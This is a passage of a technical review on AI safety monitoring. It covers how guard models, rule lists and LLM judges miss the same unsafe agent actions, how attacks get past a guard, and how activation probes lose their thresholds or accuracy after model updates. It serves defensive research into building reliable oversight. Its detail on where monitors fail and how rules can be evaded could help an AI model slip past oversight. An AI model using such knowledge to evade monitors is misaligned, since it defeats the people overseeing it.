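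With the guard model included, the full stack let 2% of requests succeed and the guard alone let 3% succeed, a difference that could be due to chance. But the full stack refused 83% of a set of 100 harmless requests, while the guard alone refused 26%. Based on the separate tests, the stack should have refused 60%. It refused 23 requests that no single safeguard had refused, partly because some safeguards change the prompt or the model's behaviour before the reply is complete.

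The guard's own success rate also depended on the attack. Under a second kind of attack, with a much smaller budget, 19% of the requests got past the guard.

### Rules alongside language models

One gate in a pair can also differ from the other by having no learned weights. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested several gates on 1,119 actions proposed by AI agents, 560 of which deserved blocking. One gate was a list of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models from OpenAI and Anthropic that judged each action.

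| Pair of gates | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The rules were slightly less accurate than Haiku, but adding them to Opus left only a quarter as many joint misses.

Yang turns these rates into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", meaning how many independent gates of the same typical accuracy would miss as few actions together:

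n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two gates is the square root of their product. For Haiku and Opus, n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge was worth about a third of an independent one. For the rules and Opus, n is about 2.1. All pairs of language models were worth between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, and all pairs of the rules with a language model were worth between 1.8 and 2.1.

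Using another company's language model helped little. Pairs that included a DeepSeek judge were worth 1.31 to 1.43 layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models. The gap nearly disappeared when Yang counted referrals to a human as misses, because judges differ in how often they refer actions to a human.

A gate's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to other gates. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses, but it caught no action that a group of three language models had missed. Yang also took each of the four possible groups of three language models and added either the original rules or the remaining language model as a fourth gate. Over the four groups, the original rules caught 86 of the missed actions and the remaining language model caught 22.

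The case for rules is weaker outside the conditions they were written for. On 87 dangerous actions in areas the rules did not target, they missed 53%. On another team's collection of risky commands, every gate missed most cases, and the rules' errors were only about halfway between complete overlap with the language models' errors and independence from them. The tests included no attackers who adapted to the gates, and someone who knew the rules' patterns could evade them. Yang also says the data do not establish independence, because the estimates of the rules' correlations are very uncertain.

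The experiment showed a practical problem with judging independence by a model's name. In 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to Claude Opus 5, the service answered with the older Opus 4.8. In 36 of those 50, the change was visible only in the log entry for each call. A developer who does not keep such logs may not know which weights a gate is running.

### Which measure a gate designer needs

All the main measures apply to the invented example of A and B. If A is the policy and B is a gate that answers each question itself and passes A's answer only when the two match, B passes 6 of A's 20 wrong answers.

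| Measure | Calculation | Result | If A and B were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 6 / 10 | 60% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, when at least one is wrong | 6 / 30 | 20% | 4% |
| Overlap of errors (φ) | (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16 | 0.38 | 0 |
| CAPA | (0.76 − 0.653) / 0.347 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Share of the policy's failures that the gate accepts | 6 / 20 | 30% | 7% |
| Joint failure | 6 / 100 | 6% | 1.3% |

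The 60% and the 6% describe the same six questions. Real data show a similar spread. On Helm, average agreement falls from 60% to about 24% if the denominator includes every question that at least one model got wrong. Tan and colleagues found a still lower overlap of 9.6% for self-consistent errors, partly because they divided by all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the other model answered correctly.

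For a gate that compares answers, joint failure is the product of three rates:

joint failure = P(policy wrong) × P(gate wrong, given policy wrong) × P(same answer, given both wrong)

In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06. Kim and colleagues measured only the last factor. A gate with a low value for that factor could still lead to more joint failures if it is wrong more often when the policy is wrong.

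A low φ can also mislead, because φ cannot reach 1 when two components have different error rates. Suppose one gate misses 5% of attacks and another misses 50%, including every attack the first misses. The second gate adds no protection, yet φ is only 0.23. We can also learn little about shared misses from a low correlation between scores, such as the one between Anthropic's probe and classifier.

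A gate designer needs to know what share of the policy's real failures the gate accepts at the threshold it will use, and its false alarm rate at that threshold. To find out how much a gate with different weights would help, the designer can run it and the current gate on the same recorded failures, with both thresholds set to give the same false alarm rate. If the policy fails on 2% of inputs, and the current gate accepts 32% of those failures while the candidate accepts 20%, switching gates would lower the joint failure rate from 0.64% to 0.4% of inputs. If the second gate will run alongside the first instead of replacing it, the useful figure is the share of failures accepted by the first gate that the second gate stops.

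## Does the gate still work after the policy is retrained?

A catch rate measured on a policy's real failures applies only to that version of the policy. Developers retrain their models often, and each new version may fail on different inputs. Terrosi and colleagues studied how retraining the policy affects a gate that shares neither weights nor sensors with it.

### A better driver and a less effective monitor

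The policy was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to drive in CARLA, an open-source traffic simulator. The gate was a conventional program that compared consecutive lidar scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching objects ahead, and braked when the distance to them became unsafe.

The researchers saved the network at five checkpoints during training and tested each one on the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. They first ran each trip without the monitor. If the car crashed, they replayed the trip with the monitor on but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, so it could prevent crashes but not cause them.

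The second and fifth checkpoints were the safest drivers:

| Traffic | Checkpoint | Crashes per km without monitor | Catch rate | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Default | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In default traffic, the extra training cut the crashes that the monitor could prevent from 0.38 to 0.17 per kilometre, but did not reduce the rest. With twice as many vehicles, preventable crashes fell from 0.52 to 0.31 per kilometre, while those the monitor could not prevent rose from 0.17 to 0.20. In this denser traffic, the extra training therefore lowered the crash rate by 26% without the monitor but raised it by 18% with the monitor.

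A developer who assumed that the catch rate measured at the second checkpoint still held at the fifth would predict 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four levels of traffic. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would be 39% too low.

Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that such reversals are common. They trained their simulated car only once, and it remained very unsafe. Even the best version crashed about once every three and a half kilometres in default traffic without the monitor. They present the result as proof that the problem can occur, so a safety argument cannot rest on the assumption that it won't. Earlier in training, between the first and second checkpoints, crashes in default traffic fell by almost half and the catch rate stayed at 76%, so the whole vehicle became much safer.

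Retraining the policy can change the gate's catch rate even when the two have separate weights. The catch rate is an average over the policy's failures, so it changes when the mix of failures changes, even if the gate gives the same verdict on every input. In the joint-failure formula, retraining changes p(x) while m(x) stays the same. In the earlier example, the policy fails on 45 easy inputs and 155 hard ones out of 10,000. Suppose retraining removes all the easy failures, nearly all of which the gate had caught. The gate still accepts about 64 of the hard ones, so its catch rate falls from 68% to 59%, although no more failures get through than before. A lower catch rate therefore doesn't always mean the system is less safe, and developers have to check the joint failure rate to find out.

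### When retraining moves the features

If a gate reads the policy's activations, retraining the policy also changes the gate's input, so the same prompt can get a different score.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, explain why unchanged behaviour does not guarantee that a probe still works. If all of a model's final hidden states were multiplied by an invertible matrix and the output layer were adjusted to undo the change, the model would give the same outputs, but an old probe on those states would give different scores. They also prove the converse, that under mild conditions, if two models give identical output scores for every input, a single invertible linear map turns one model's final hidden states into the other's.

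Real updates usually start from the old weights, so they tend to move the features much less than this. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes 30 versions of a model, each fine-tuned to play a different persona. Probes refitted to these versions had nearly the same direction as the original probe (cosine similarity of about 0.97, where 1 means the same direction).

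#### Probes carried from base models to their successors

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested larger changes. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to separate safe from unsafe prompts that contain similar alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". He then applied each probe, unchanged, to the developer's chat version of its base model and to a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the same base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model.

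Each model has a direction in activation space that runs from its average activation on safe prompts to its average activation on unsafe prompts. Rotation here is the angle between the base model's direction and the successor's.

| Base model | AUROC on base | Change on distilled model | Rotation | Change on chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 35° | −0.006 | 34° |
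| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35° | +0.017 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31° | +0.027 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 31° | +0.006 | 17° |

The probes kept almost all their accuracy, although the test was too small to rule out losses of a few hundredths. Changes were also small on a separate set of prompts, ranging from −0.015 to +0.053.

If the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds, an old probe keeps a share of their separation equal to the cosine of the rotation angle, so it still keeps 87% after a 30° rotation. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98%. Some of the rotation may have been at right angles to the probe's weights, where it does not affect the score. The two kinds of prompt were also slightly easier to separate in the successors. The angle did not reliably predict whether a probe still worked, so Tsatsos recommends measuring the transfer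 directly.

### Good rankings with bad thresholds

AUROC measures only how a probe ranks prompts, but a gate also needs a threshold. On the separate set of prompts, Tsatsos used each probe's untuned default threshold. When applied to the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled models.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model with a newer version. Across 18 tests on 16 public updates, the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. No probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.006.

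When the base version of Mistral-7B became a chat model, false alarms rose from 1% to 15%, the largest increase, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The one large decrease was more dangerous. After a later update of the same chat model, the share of harmful prompts the probe flagged fell from 74% to 37%, even though its AUROC stayed above 0.97.

If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update then raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, for harmful and harmless prompts alike, the same threshold flags about 15% of harmless prompts, but the ranking and the AUROC don't change. Real updates also change the spread of the scores. In 57 of 63 tests, the changes in mean and spread together accounted for the change in the false alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5.

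Checking AUROC after an update would miss most cases in which false alarms doubled or halved. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, a rule based on a large drop in AUROC or a very low AUROC flagged only 2% of these cases. Comparing the mean and spread of harmless prompts' scores before and after the update flagged 92%.

The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests in one group of updates, most of which turned base models into chat models. In the other group, mostly updates to existing chat models, it at least doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. But the groups also differed in prompt format, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

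Safety training may disturb a harmfulness probe more than other training does. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps, the false alarm rate at the worst layer rose to 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times with safety data. They ran each kind of training only once. Retraining is riskier still if it uses the gate's own score as a training signal. Wehner and Fritz (2025) warn in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* that a monitor may stop being reliable once it becomes a training target.

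#### When the ranking fails too

Some updates also damage the ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of probe on two small chat models and tested them after twelve kinds of update. The updates included quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of tests after quantization, 43% after LoRA, and 54% after quantization followed by LoRA.

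The damage depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% of those for harmful requests and 8% of those for requests that a model should refuse. Duan suggests that detecting personal information depends on finer details of the text, which fine-tuning disturbs more easily.

These losses are much larger than those in the other two studies, and the reason is unclear. The median AUROC loss was about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's LoRA experiments, compared with 0.037 in Duan's. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Duan pooled results from six layers, while Shire and Kim used the layer where the probe had worked best before the update. Duan's probes also read only the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens.

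The three studies tested whether a probe still detects harmful or sensitive prompts after the policy is updated, but none tested whether it catches the prompts that the updated policy mishandles.

### Repairing a probe

The easiest repair is to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and chose a threshold so that the gate again flagged 1% of them. In all nine cases they tested, the average false alarm rate returned to within 2% of its target. This requires no new labels, but the stored prompts must resemble those the designer used to set the original threshold.

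Resetting the threshold does not necessarily restore detection. After the Mistral update that raised false alarms to 15%, the probe with its new threshold flagged 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update.

Designers can also try to convert the new model's activations back into the old model's. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a linear map between their activations. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, by the lenient standard of recovering half the lost AUROC or exceeding an AUROC of 0.70. But Shire and Kim found that this repair often left the threshold wrong. The false alarm rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one kind of map, and in 13 of 27 with another.

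Refitting the probe on labelled examples is more dependable. In 42 cases that Duan examined, a retrained probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the updated models still contained the information but represented it differently. Refitting can also produce a better gate than the original. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that probes for truth made fewer errors on later, post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on its base model, regardless of the number of labels. In Tsatsos's experiments, probes trained on the successor models did better than the base models' probes in all eight comparisons on the main set of prompts and in six of eight on the separate set. A designer who keeps the old probe may miss some of this improvement.

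#### A probe designed to be portable

A probe can also read quantities that are less likely to change. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each input by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed example prompts, called anchors. Rotating the whole activation space doesn't change these angles. After an update, the designer only has to run the anchors through the new model, without labelling anything.

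These probes held up better than ordinary ones after LoRA fine-tuning. They also worked across unrelated models, keeping on average at least 85% of their AUROC above chance. But they sometimes failed completely. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem scored 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, close to chance, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored about 0.79. So a designer would still need labelled examples to check that the probe works on the new model.

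### What an update costs

Another way to keep the features fixed is to freeze a copy of the old policy and use it only to supply activations to the gate. The copy needs only the layers up to the one the probe reads. But it has to process every input separately, which removes most of the savings from sharing.

The table compares the frozen copy with a refitted probe, an old probe with a new threshold, and a separate model. The compute figures for the probes and the separate model come from Cunningham and colleagues and are for Claude models. The figure for the frozen copy assumes a probe on a middle layer.

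| Gate | Extra compute, as a share of the policy's | Work on the gate after an update | What to re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probe with a new threshold | About 0.1% | Rescore stored harmless prompts | False alarms and catch rate |
| Refitted probe | About 0.1% | Rerun labelled prompts, refit, set a threshold | False alarms and catch rate |
| Probe on a frozen copy of the old policy | About 50% | None | Catch rate, and false alarms if it reads replies |
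| Separate smaller model | About 25% | None | Catch rate, and false alarms if it reads replies |

If the gate is a separate model or a frozen copy of the policy and reads only the user's prompt, retraining the policy does not change the gate's verdict on a given prompt, so its false alarm rate on harmless prompts stays the same. If the gate also reads replies, a change in the policy's writing style could affect its scores.

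Developers have to measure the catch rate again after retraining, whatever kind of gate they use, because it depends on which inputs the new policy fails on. As the policy improves, they have to check more outputs to measure it. To estimate a catch rate of 68% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, they need about 330 failures. If the policy fails on 2% of inputs, they have to check about 17,000 outputs to find that many. If retraining lowers the failure rate to 0.5%, they have to check about 67,000.

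Developers can save some of this work by running the new policy on inputs that made the old one fail. Inputs that still cause failures are useful test cases for the gate. But a test limited to old failures cannot reveal new ones, such as the additional crashes that the lidar monitor did not prevent in heavy traffic. Terrosi and colleagues therefore recommend testing the policy and gate together after every change to the policy, even though this takes much more work than testing them separately.
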